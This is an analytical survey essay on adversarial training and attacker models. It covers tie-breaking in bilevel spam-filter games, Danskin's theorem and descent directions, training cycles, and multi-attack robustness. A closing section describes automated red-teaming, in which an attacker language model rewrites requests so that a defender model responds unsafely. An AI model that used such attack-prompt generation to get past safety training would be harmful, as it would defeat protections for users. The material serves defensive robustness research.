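All three models use the worst-case rule, so comparing them can't show what the rule contributes. Benfield and colleagues attribute their improvement over the 2011 model to dropping the assumptions of convexity and a unique best response. But neither of their classification models has ties that affect the learner's loss. The extra training data, the way the program generates that data, and the solver are all more plausible explanations.

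The equations of the 2024 model have the same exact solutions under both tie-breaking rules. An optimistic version would only reverse the sign of the term containing ζ², and that term is zero at any exact solution. The solver stops at approximate solutions, which could differ between the two versions. Rerunning the experiment with the opposite sign would be an easy way to check whether they do.

The restricted experiments don't test the effect of dropping convexity either. Benfield and colleagues illustrate a non-convex set of permitted changes with a negative similarity threshold, which allows vectors that point away from the original. But their experiments used only positive thresholds, for which the permitted vectors form a convex cone. The attacker's logistic loss is also convex.

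The email and review tests are also limited because the people who wrote the later spam never saw these filters. They were responding to the filters in use at the time, or changing their messages for unrelated reasons such as new products. The tests therefore measure how well a classifier copes with change over time. This is useful to know, but a filter that does well on them could still be easy for someone who studies it to evade.

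### Comparisons of the optimistic and pessimistic rules

None of the experiments so far includes an optimistic version of the same model. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*. They report that the pessimistic approach has advantages over the optimistic one in cross-corpus spam classification, where the training and test emails come from different collections.

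The training method comes from *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (Cao, Zeng and Zhang, 2025). It keeps a candidate evasion and a reference evasion. In each round, it moves the candidate one step towards greater harm to the learner, with a penalty for any extra loss to the attacker, and moves the reference one step towards a lower loss for the attacker. It then adjusts the classifier by one step. It never has to solve the attacker's problem completely, so it suits large datasets better than the methods of Benfield and colleagues, which need second derivatives.

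An advantage in such a comparison is evidence for worst-case tie-breaking only if both versions have the same attacker, features and amount of tuning, and if the attacker's best evasions differ in the harm they do. The two versions need different solvers, because one maximises the learner's loss over the attacker's best responses and the other minimises it, so an advantage may come from one solver converging better than the other. The convergence theorems of Cao and colleagues also require the learner's loss to be concave in the attacker's move, so like Stein and Zemkoho's theorem, they don't cover a spam filter with a logistic loss.

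Two other comparisons of the rules, neither involving an attacker, suggest that preparing for the worst tie can help. Cao and colleagues also found advantages for the pessimistic rule in problems where an optimiser acts on a model's predictions, for instance by choosing a route from predicted travel times. Several routes may have the same predicted time but different actual times. *Hyperparameter Tuning Through Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization* (2024) deals with settings under which several trained models fit the training data equally well. It recommends settings for which even the worst of these models does well on validation data, and reports better results on test data.

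### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test of worst-case tie-breaking needs evasions that are equally good for the attacker but differ in the harm they do. Researchers could write 20 acceptable rewordings of each spam message and let the attacker choose among them. With so few options, a program can check every one and find all the best evasions of any filter, so errors in solving the attacker's problem can't affect the result. Ties will be common if the attacker cares only about getting through and changing few words. To make the tied rewordings differ in harm, some could link to a fake login page and others contain only an advertisement.

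The researchers would then train one filter under the optimistic rule, one under the pessimistic rule and one under the assumption that attackers choose randomly among tied evasions. Everything else would stay the same, including the starting points and the number of settings tried. They would choose the settings on one year's messages and test each filter once on messages from later years. They would also report how often ties occur at the trained filters and how far apart the optimistic and pessimistic losses are. If the two losses are equal for every filter the program evaluates, the researchers can't learn anything about tie-breaking from the experiment.

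In the test, the attackers should respond to each finished filter, breaking ties in the learner's favour in one run, against it in another and at random in a third. The pessimistic filter will probably do best when ties go against the learner, since it was trained for that case, so the more important result is how much it loses in the other two runs. In the example with the short text and the large picture, the pessimistic provider's strict filter always loses 5. If tied spammers send the picture with probability p, the optimistic provider's lax filter loses 2 + 8p on average, which is better whenever p is below 3/8. A provider would therefore also need to know how real spammers choose between evasions that work equally well for them.

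## Is the gradient at one worst-case input enough for adversarial training?

Most adversarial training programs find one worst-case alteration of each example and train only on that one. When several alterations are equally bad, though, training on each can change the classifier differently. Danskin's theorem justifies using just one when the worst case is unique, but not in general.

### What Danskin's theorem says

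Let R(w) be the robust loss on an example x with label y, which is the highest value of L(w, x′, y) over the permitted alterations, and let S(w) be the set of alterations that reach it. The theorem assumes that the permitted set A(x) is closed and bounded, and that L has a gradient ∇L with respect to w that changes continuously with both w and x′. If w moves in a direction h, the robust loss then changes at the rate

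R′(w; h) = max { h·∇L(w, x′, y) : x′ ∈ S(w) }.

Only the alterations in S(w) matter, because a very small change in w can't make a clearly lower loss the maximum. Among the tied losses, the one that rises most (or falls least) becomes the new maximum.

If S(w) has one member, R has a gradient, and it equals the gradient of L at that member. Training on a single worst-case input is then ordinary gradient descent on the robust loss. Some papers leave out the condition that S(w) has one member. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for instance, states that, by the theorem, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the optimum. It adds that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the reason it gives is that training programs only approximate the maximum.

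### The mistake in the corollary

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in an appendix. Let g be the gradient at any one of the worst-case alterations. If g isn't zero, they claim, then −g is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step against g lowers the robust loss. Their proof applies the theorem to h = g and finds that

R′(w; g) ≥ g·g = ‖g‖² > 0.

This shows that R rises along g, but not that it falls along −g. For a differentiable function, reversing the direction reverses the sign of the rate of change. A maximum of tied losses, however, can rise in both directions. For example, |w|, the larger of w and −w, rises on both sides of 0.

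Moving w in the direction −g changes R at the rate R′(w; −g), which is the largest value of −g·∇L over the tied alterations. This rate is negative only if g makes an angle of less than 90° with the gradient at each of those alterations.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, identified the error and gave a counterexample in which the step raises the robust loss at any learning rate. Volkan Cevher, a co-author of both this paper and the one by Robey and colleagues, used a simpler case in a lecture on the latter. The loss is w·x′ and the attacker picks x′ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is |w|. At w = 0, every x′ gives a loss of 0. Choosing x′ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step against it raises the robust loss. This refutes the corollary, although w = 0 already minimizes the robust loss, so no step could have lowered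 it.

### Two tied losses

The mistake costs more when a better direction exists. Suppose that a classifier has two parameters and the attacker has two permitted alterations, p and q. Apart from a constant that both share, the losses are

L(p) = w₁ + 3w₂ and L(q) = w₁ − w₂.

The losses on p and q are equal at w = (0, 0), where their gradients are (1, 3) and (1, −1). A step against (1, 3) lowers the loss on p at rate 10 but raises the loss on q at rate 2, so the robust loss rises at rate 2. Both losses are linear, so a shorter step doesn't help. Training on q instead also raises the robust loss, because a step against (1, −1) raises the loss on p at rate 2.

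A weighted average of the two gradients does work. If p has weight α, the average is (1, 4α − 1). This is shortest at α = 1/4, where it equals (1, 0), and a step against it lowers both losses at rate 1.

The shortest weighted average, v, works for any finite number of tied gradients. Its inner product with each of them is at least ‖v‖², because otherwise mixing a little of that gradient into v would give a shorter average. A step against v therefore lowers every tied loss at a rate of at least ‖v‖², and no other direction of the same length lowers the robust loss faster. If v is zero, no descent direction exists. In Cevher's example, the gradients 1 and −1 average to 0, so w correctly stays where it is.

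Training on one alteration at a time can still make progress. The next table shows the steps of a program that starts at the tie, picks p, and then always trains on the current worst case with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step | Trained on | w | L(p) | L(q) | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | p | (−0.1, −0.3) | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | q | (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
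| 3 | q | (−0.3, −0.1) | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | q | (−0.4, 0) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The robust loss rises at step 1 and then falls. After four steps the program has trained once on p and three times on q, which matches the weights of 1/4 and 3/4 in the shortest average, and it ends exactly where four steps against (1, 0) would have taken it. The match usually won't be exact, but in general, if a step makes another alteration worse, the program trains on that alteration next.

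*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a version of Danskin's theorem that applies when the loss is convex in the parameters. In that case, the gradient at any worst-case input is a subgradient of R, the slope of a flat surface that touches R at w and never lies above it. A step against a subgradient may raise R, but if the step is short enough and w isn't yet optimal, it brings w closer to the optimum. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so this guarantee doesn't extend to it.

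### Combining several gradients

Latorre and colleagues turned the shortest weighted average into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe one training step as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of examples and searches for a worst-case alteration of each by projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the search from M different starting points, which gives M alterations per example.
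2. For each starting point, it averages the gradients of the loss over the batch. This gives M gradients.
3. It finds the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted average of these M gradients as short as possible.
4. It divides this average by its length and moves the parameters against it.

Searching for alterations takes most of the time in adversarial training. DDi runs this search M times per step, while standard training runs it once. DDi also treats the M alterations as having equal losses, although the losses are usually only close.

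Averaging over the batch before combining the gradients can make it impossible to recover the direction the method needs. Suppose a batch has two examples, each with the tied alterations p and q from above. From one starting point the program finds p for the first example and q for the second, and from another it finds the reverse. Both batch gradients are then (1, 1), so no weighting of them gives the needed direction, (1, 0). A step against (1, 1) lowers the loss on p but leaves the loss on q unchanged, so the robust loss doesn't fall at first. Using more starting points makes this less likely, since the program will probably find p for both examples, or q for both, from some of them.

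### Results on images and text

Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They report that robustness rose faster early in training than with standard PGD training, and that training was more stable. The networks that showed these gains had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch. Standard PGD training did better on networks with batch normalisation and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They say that current theory can't explain this.

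The theory leaves these components out. ReLU units put kinks in the loss, so it no longer has a gradient everywhere. Batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the others in the batch, so the attacker's problem can no longer be solved separately for each image. Cevher's slides also list momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one, so the parameters don't move in the direction DDi has calculated. Momentum may also give standard training some of DDi's benefit, because it averages gradients from successive worst cases.

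Raina and colleagues tried DDi on text classifiers and at first saw a large gain. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, an ordinarily trained classifier was about 20% accurate under both a word-replacement attack and a character-changing attack. With DDi, accuracy was 61% and 67% respectively. But the DDi classifier was almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction, right or wrong. The attacks search for edits that lower the classifier's confidence, and they could hardly detect which edits helped when confidence was that high.

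An attacker can get around this by dividing the classifier's scores by a constant, called a temperature, that lowers its confidence to a realistic level. The division doesn't change which class scores highest, so edits that fool the adjusted copy also fool the original. The table gives accuracy under attack before and after this correction for three methods, all of which divide the gradient by its length.

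| Training | Word attack | Corrected | Character attack | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 21.4% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| PGD, one alteration | 64.5% | 25.2% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| DDi | 61.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

Most of the apparent gain came from dividing the gradient by its length, since ordinary training also gains from this. When Raina and colleagues shortened only unusually long gradients instead, DDi's average confidence on altered reviews fell from 99.9% to 86.1%, about the same as for ordinary training. Dividing by the length probably has this effect because gradients normally shrink once a classifier gets its training examples right, and rescaling them to full length keeps pushing its confidence up.

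After the correction, DDi did no better than PGD with one alteration. Raina and colleagues sped up training by altering the numerical vectors that represent the words rather than the words themselves, so their test provides little evidence about images. It does show that a fair comparison of the two methods has to rescale the gradient in both or in neither.

### How often does training meet a harmful tie?

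The corollary is false as stated, but exact ties with conflicting gradients are rare. Under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, R is locally Lipschitz: near any w, it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Such a function has a gradient at every w outside a set of zero volume. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to losses that are locally Lipschitz but are themselves not differentiable everywhere, as with ReLU units.

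Wherever R and the tied losses have gradients, all the worst-case gradients are equal. Suppose that two tied alterations had different gradients, g and k. R would rise at a rate of at least g·(g − k) in the direction g − k, and at least −k·(g − k) in the opposite direction. These rates would add up to at least ‖g − k‖², which is positive, but they must add up to zero where R has a gradient. So if two worst-case alterations cause the same loss at every nearby w, their gradients here are the same, and it makes no difference to the training step which one the program uses.

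Mądry and colleagues use a similar argument to dismiss the kinks from ReLU units, saying that training will never land exactly on one. But a training step can cross a kink without landing on it. In the example with p and q, the two losses are equal wherever w₂ = 0, which puts a kink in the robust loss there. At w = (0, 0.01), the worst case is p alone, the robust loss is 0.03, and its gradient is (1, 3). With a learning rate of 0.1, a step against this gradient raises the robust loss to 0.19, because q becomes the worst case partway through the step. A step against (1, 0) would have lowered it to −0.07. The gradient step lowers the robust loss only if the learning rate is below 0.02, and this limit shrinks in proportion to the distance from the kink.

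Training also moves w towards the kink at w₂ = 0. When w₂ is positive, the worst case is p and the step lowers w₂; when w₂ is negative, the worst case is q and the step raises it. w₂ soon swings back and forth across 0, and only a lower learning rate reduces the swings.

The problem may be milder with many training examples. Different examples have kinks at different values of w, so a step that crosses a few of them can still lower the average loss. Standard training also starts each search from a new random point, so it can find p on one pass through the data and q on the next. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on altered inputs fall steadily during training, which fits this account.

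They also found that the alterations reached from different starting points were almost at right angles to one another, and Cevher's slides show similar gaps. But two very different alterations can lead to the same change in the parameters. Whether a step backfires depends on the angle between the gradients with respect to w, which neither of these measurements covers.

An inexact search is a separate problem. PGD may stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby alterations but not the highest possible. Mądry and colleagues reply that training on such a point still lowers the loss at that alteration. It does, but the robust loss can rise at the same time, as it does in the example while the loss on p falls at rate 10. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* adds that the gradient can be zero at an alteration that isn't the true worst case, so training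 stops even though the robust loss could still fall.

### The surrogate loss as a tie-breaking rule

For an attacker who only wants to cause an error, every permitted alteration that causes one is equally good, but the learner's surrogate loss differs between them. Training on the alteration with the highest cross-entropy therefore means choosing one that the attacker has no reason to prefer.

With two classes, choosing the alteration with the highest cross-entropy is exactly the pessimistic rule. Cross-entropy rises as the probability of the correct class falls, and the classifier errs once that probability drops below one half. So if any permitted alteration causes an error, the one with the highest cross-entropy does too, and it gives the learner the highest loss. If no alteration causes an error, they all fail equally, and the pessimistic rule again picks the one with the highest loss.

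With more classes, as in the earlier 100-class example, the alteration with the highest cross-entropy may not cause an error. The next table uses invented probabilities and adds a tie between two alterations that do cause errors.

| Alteration | Correct class | Wrong class 1 | Wrong class 2 | Cross-entropy | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.08 | No |
| b | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.92 | Yes |
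| c | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.05 | Yes |

An attacker who wants the classifier to make an error has no preference between b and c. The pessimistic rule picks c, which is worse for the learner. Standard adversarial training picks a, which doesn't fool the classifier.

The surrogate can still guarantee robustness on some inputs, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that it voids all such guarantees. An error requires the correct class to have a probability of at most one half, which means a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the highest cross-entropy over all permitted alterations of an input is below 0.69, none of them can cause an error. On harder tasks, however, this maximum is above 0.69 for many inputs, and it then doesn't show whether an error exists.

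### Separate aims for the attacker and the learner

In the model of Robey and colleagues, the attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class outscores the correct one. They prove that if the largest margin over all wrong classes and permitted alterations is positive, the alteration that achieves it causes an error. If the largest margin is zero or negative, no permitted alteration causes an error, so all of them are equally good for the attacker. Either way, the alteration with the largest margin is a best response for the attacker. In the table, that alteration is b, the error that gives the learner the smallest loss.

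The method can still limit errors. If any error exists, every best response is an error and has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so the learner can use any of them to bound its error rate. The one with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound.

The Best Targeted Attack (BETA) runs a separate search for each wrong class. At each step, it changes the image to raise that class's margin and moves the result back into the permitted set. It then keeps the alteration with the largest margin across all the searches. Training updates the network to lower the cross-entropy at this alteration.

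Robey and colleagues compared this with standard PGD training and two variants of it, TRADES and MART, on CIFAR-10. For each network, they tested the version that did best on validation data and the version from the end of training. The table gives each version's lowest accuracy across their five attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images, best version | Under attack, best version | Under attack, last version |
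|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The best versions differ little, but networks trained by methods other than BETA lose two to four points of accuracy under attack by the end of training. This is robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images peaks and then declines as training continues. Robey and colleagues attribute it to the surrogate in the attacker's objective, since networks trained with BETA hardly show it.

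Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. With ten classes, BETA runs nine searches per image, so ten steps of it take about nine times as much computation as ten steps of PGD. Running PGD from nine starting points and keeping the alteration with the highest cross-entropy would show how much of the gain comes from the extra searches.

When used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, on nine of the most robust published models. BETA used 30 steps and one start, compared with 100 steps and five starts for AutoAttack. With the same 30 steps, an existing attack that also targets one wrong class at a time did at least as well as BETA on all nine models.

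Giving the two sides separate aims also means that Danskin's theorem no longer supports the training step when there are more than two classes. A change in w can move the largest margin to an alteration with a different cross-entropy, but BETA training holds the alteration fixed when it computes the gradient. This can give the wrong slope, as it did for the spam filter with a squared cost. With two classes, the theorem still applies because the largest margin and the highest cross-entropy occur at the same alterations.

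## Does training against one attack protect against other equally good ones?

Robust loss is the highest loss that any permitted alteration can cause, so a classifier with a low robust loss is safe from all of them, including those that never came up in training. But training lowers the loss only at the alterations its search finds. Whether other attacks still work depends on why the search missed them.

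If two alterations of an image tie for worst and the program trains on one, the other may become the worst. A good search then finds it at the next step, as in the example with p and q. Continued training therefore closes the gap unless it keeps cycling between alterations.

Training against a weak attack leaves a more serious gap. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. It classified 79.86% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 0.12% under PGD with 20 steps. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255, so PGD was a much stronger attack within the same limit, not an equally good one. Another defence, feature scattering, had 70.85% accuracy under the same PGD attack but only 37.45% under an attack on the network's internal features.

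Other attacks break the limit that training assumed, for instance by changing a few pixels a lot instead of every pixel a little. Even a perfect search within that limit can't find them.

It isn't always clear which of these explanations applies. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a Go-playing program, that lures it into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions where this attack was under way, and over six months the original attacker's win rate fell significantly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a later attack that still relies on a ring but tends to leave many stones one move from capture. The two forms may have been equally good from the start, since an attacker scored only on winning gains nothing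 by choosing one winning attack over another. Or the later form may have become worth using only once KataGo could defend against the earlier one.

### When training goes round in circles

Suppose a spam filter has one feature and one weight w. The feature is 0.1 for legitimate mail (y = 1) and −0.1 for spam (y = −1), and the attacker may shift it by up to 0.2 in any message. The learner minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·w·x′), plus a penalty of w²/2, where x′ is the shifted feature. In each round, the attacker finds the most damaging shifts for the current weight, and the learner then finds the best weight for the shifted messages.

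| Round | Feature of legitimate mail after the attack | Learner's best weight | Robust loss, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.015 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.035 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.075 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.035 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.075 |

The attacker can always push the feature across zero, so the learner reverses the sign of the weight every time. The result is worse than without adversarial training. The best weight is 0, which gives a robust loss of 1.

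When the learner's weight w is 0, every shift is equally good for the attacker. If the attacker moves both kinds of mail to exactly 0, the learner has no reason to change the weight, so this shift and w = 0 form a Nash equilibrium. If the attacker instead moves every message by the full 0.2 towards the wrong class, or leaves the messages alone, the learner's best weight is no longer 0. The best weight does stay at 0 if the attacker moves three quarters of the messages in each class by 0.2 towards the wrong class and the rest by 0.2 the other way, because the average feature is then 0 in both classes.

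Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove a general version for linear classifiers. They assume the features are independent given the label and that each feature's mean has the same size but opposite signs in the two classes. They call a feature non-robust if the attacker can shift it by at least the size of its mean. A non-robust feature with a positive weight in one round gets a zero or negative weight in the next, and vice versa. For one family of data, they show that the classifier never converges if there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on the weights is strong enough.

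The game still has an equilibrium, and its classifier gives every non-robust feature a weight of 0. This classifier is also unique. Let U(δ, w) be the loss, including the penalty, when the attacker plays δ and the learner plays w. If (δ, u) and (δ′, v) are both equilibria, neither side can gain by switching to its move in the other equilibrium, so

U(δ′, u) ≤ U(δ, u) ≤ U(δ, v) ≤ U(δ′, v) ≤ U(δ′, u).

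The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal, and u and v are equally good against δ. The penalty ensures that each attack has only one best classifier, so u and v must be the same.

The attack in this equilibrium is a best response that the usual worst-case formula doesn't give. The learner can reach the same classifier without finding that attack. Balcan and colleagues put the formula for the worst shift into the loss and minimise the loss over w, so the attack changes with the weights. They prove that this method also gives non-robust features a weight of 0.

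In one experiment with artificial data, one feature was right 70% of the time, and about 2,000 others were individually weak but very informative together. The attacker could shift each weak feature by twice its mean. Alternating training had 100% accuracy on unaltered data but 0% under attack, while the method with the formula had 70% on both. A second experiment used linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% with alternating training and about 80% with the formula.

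In the digit experiment, the learner took five gradient steps before the attacker moved again. With one step, the two methods were about equally robust. Alternating training lost about 10 percentage points of robustness with two steps and almost 20 with three. Standard adversarial training of neural networks takes one step per search for an attack, so this kind of cycling is a greater risk when a learner retrains thoroughly on one set of attacks before collecting the next.

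### Conflicts between training examples

*AT-Field* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for cycles among the training examples themselves. If the network treats two examples from different batches as similar but their labels differ, a step that lowers the loss on one can raise it on the other. The paper argues that this happens more often in adversarial training because an altered image resembles images of the wrong class.

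Their claim that such conflicts prevent convergence is stronger than their proof supports. They approximate each batch's loss by a linear function and conclude that two batches must either agree or be directly opposed, but two gradients can also partly agree or be at right angles. Even directly opposed batches don't have to cause lasting cycles. If one batch has the loss (w − 1)² and the other (w + 1)², alternating steps with a learning rate of 0.1 eventually move w back and forth between about 0.11 and −0.11, around the best value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.01, the range shrinks to between about 0.01 and −0.01.

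The AT-Field method finds the unaltered image most similar to each altered one and trains on both, giving the unaltered image a weight of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.25% to 83.07%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 48.58%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on unaltered images rose by about two points, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.1 points. Choosing the extra images at random removed the benefit on CIFAR-10, so similarity seems to matter. Training takes 20% to 50% more compute. The method deals with conflicts between examples and doesn't look for other equally damaging alterations of the same image.

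### Training on several kinds of attack

A learner that expects more than one kind of attack can enlarge the permitted set. Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine three limits on the change δ to an image. The ℓ∞ limit applies to the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ2 limit to the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 limit to the sum of the absolute changes. The learner solves

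minimise over w: the average over examples of max { L(w, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε∞ or ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂ or ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε₁ }.

One way to approximate this maximum is to run a separate search for each kind of attack and train on the worst result. Multi steepest descent (MSD) runs a single search instead. At every step, it tries one move for each kind of attack and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

A third method trains on the results of all three searches, which changes the objective to the sum of the three maximum losses. This sum can be low even when the model is weak against one kind of attack. For example, losses of 1, 1 and 4 have a lower sum than three losses of 2.5, but an attacker who can choose the kind of attack would cause a loss of 4 instead of 2.5.

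The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack on it.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst of three searches | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
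| All three searches | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks does badly against ℓ1 attacks because it never trained on them. The network trained only on ℓ1 attacks fails even against ℓ1 attacks, because the gradient search used in training was too weak. It resists that search reasonably well, but attacks that use only the network's decisions still fool it.

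Weak search also seems to explain much of the gap between MSD and training on the worst of three searches. The two methods have the same objective, so with perfect searches they would train on equally bad alterations. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% accuracy against all attacks, compared with 42.1% for the worst-of-three method and 34.9% for training on all three. Nearly all the networks in the MNIST tuning runs scored above 50% against gradient attacks alone, and most of the drop in accuracy when all attacks were counted came from one that doesn't use gradients. The worst-of-three method was also hard to tune. It passed 40% accuracy in only a tenth of the configurations tried, whereas MSD passed 50% in about four tenths of them.

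These scores are several years old, so they are a poor guide to what is possible now. Xu and colleagues, for example, mention later methods that improve adversarial training by adding images generated by diffusion models.

### Training on a distribution of attacks

Dong and colleagues stay with one kind of attack but replace the single worst alteration with a probability distribution p over alterations. The learner solves

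minimise over w: the average over examples of max over p: { E_p[L(w, x + δ, y)] + λH(p) }.

E_p is the average over alterations drawn from p, and H(p) is the entropy of p, which is higher when p is more spread out. Without the entropy term, a distribution that always picks one worst alteration is optimal. If several alterations tie for worst, spreading the probability among them is just as good without the entropy term and better with it.

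If the program can choose any distribution, the best one has a density proportional to e^(L/λ), which is the logit rule again with 1/λ as the attacker's reliability. Suppose the attacker has three options with losses of 2, 2 and 1.9. With λ = 0.01, the value Dong and colleagues used, the two tied options each get almost exactly half the probability. With λ = 0.1, the weaker option gets about 16%. The regularised game in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) also lets the classifier choose at random.

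The entropy term can also draw training away from the worst case. Suppose one small region of alterations has a loss of 2 and another region, 100 times as large, has a loss of 1.98. With λ = 0.01, about 93% of the probability goes to the larger region, where the attacks are slightly less harmful.

In practice, the program has to choose from a restricted family of distributions. The simplest version draws the change to each pixel value independently, so it can't represent two separate worst cases well. Suppose the worst alterations of two pixels are to brighten the first and darken the second, or the reverse. To cover both equally, the program must brighten each pixel half the time and darken it otherwise, which wastes half its samples on brightening both pixels or darkening both. The family may also contain more than one best distribution, since a distribution centred on either worst case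 could do equally well.

A more flexible version, which uses a neural network to generate the alterations, did no better on CIFAR-10 in 2020. When images counted as correct only if the network withstood every attack on them, accuracy was 48.26% with standard PGD training, 50.56% with independent pixels and 49.81% with the flexible generator. When Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with better training settings, such as stopping training early, the version with independent pixels beat PGD training by only 0.8 points against a 100-step PGD attack. It also takes about five times as long to train.

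Dong and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity. Against an ordinarily trained network, alterations drawn from their distribution were 1.95 apart on average, compared with 1.56 for PGD from random starting points. More entropy generally made the network more robust, up to a point. But these results don't show that the distribution covered attacks tied for worst. Training on random variations around a single worst case could also smooth the loss near each image, and Dong and colleagues did find a smoother loss.

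### The attacker as a set of programs

Real attackers use search programs that rarely find the true maximum. Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, build this into the objective. The attacker has k programs, and program i returns the alteration A_i(w) when the classifier has parameters w. The learner solves

minimise over w: max { L(w, A_i(w)) : i = 1, …, k }.

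The list can include the same program with several random starting points. The learner then minimises the average of this maximum over the random draws. The attacker always has a best option because it compares only k results. If several programs tie, the learner can use the gradient for any one of them, or any weighted average of their gradients.

The learner also has to account for how a program's output changes with w. Suppose the loss is w·x′ − x′²/2, and the attacker takes one gradient step from x′ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. It stops at x′ = 0.5w, where the loss is 0.375w² and its slope with respect to w is 0.75w. If the learner holds x′ fixed, it gets a slope of 0.5w instead. At the true maximum, x′ = w, both calculations give w.

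Fiez and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this objective approaches a stationary point and can't cycle forever. The guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the maximum, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that a single step at a tie can raise the loss. They tested the method on a small image-generation problem where the usual alternating updates circle the solution. Their method moved steadily to the solution, mainly because the opponent restarted its search each time instead of continuing from its last position.

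The proof requires each program's output to vary smoothly with w. Plain gradient ascent qualifies, but PGD doesn't, because moving the image back into the permitted set introduces kinks. Fiez and colleagues therefore left out this projection in their MNIST experiment, so only the number and size of the steps limited the attacker. Training that accounted for how the attack changes with w made the network more robust than standard training did, but took up to twice as much computation per step. The theoretical bound on how fast the output can change grows exponentially with the number of steps, though Fiez and colleagues saw no such growth in practice.

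This objective protects the learner only against the listed programs. A different program may find a more harmful alteration, as the PGD attack did against the network trained on one-step attacks.

### Attack prompts for language models

Developers also train language models against attacks, often using a second model to rewrite requests so that the first responds unsafely. In a common procedure, they train this attacker, then train the defender on the attacker's prompts, and repeat. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, call this procedure inefficient and potentially unstable. As in the alternating training that cycles in Balcan and colleagues' model, each side can adapt fully to the other's last move.

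Paulus and colleagues instead update both models together. Let ρ(x | s) be the probability that the attacker turns a request s into the prompt x. Its objective is

maximise over ρ: the average of R(s, x, y) − β log(ρ(x | s)/ρ₀(x | s)).

R is the attacker's reward when the defender gives the response y, and ρ₀ is the attacker model before this training. The second term penalises the attacker for moving away from ρ₀, with strength β. The defender has a similar objective with its own reward. The game isn't zero-sum, because in a zero-sum game the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

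The penalty makes the best distribution unique and proportional to ρ₀(x | s)·e^(R̄/β), where R̄ is the average reward for the prompt x. Two prompts that work equally well therefore keep their original proportions. If the original model was nine times as likely to write one as the other, the attacker will use it nine times as often. An entropy term would instead make the two equally likely.

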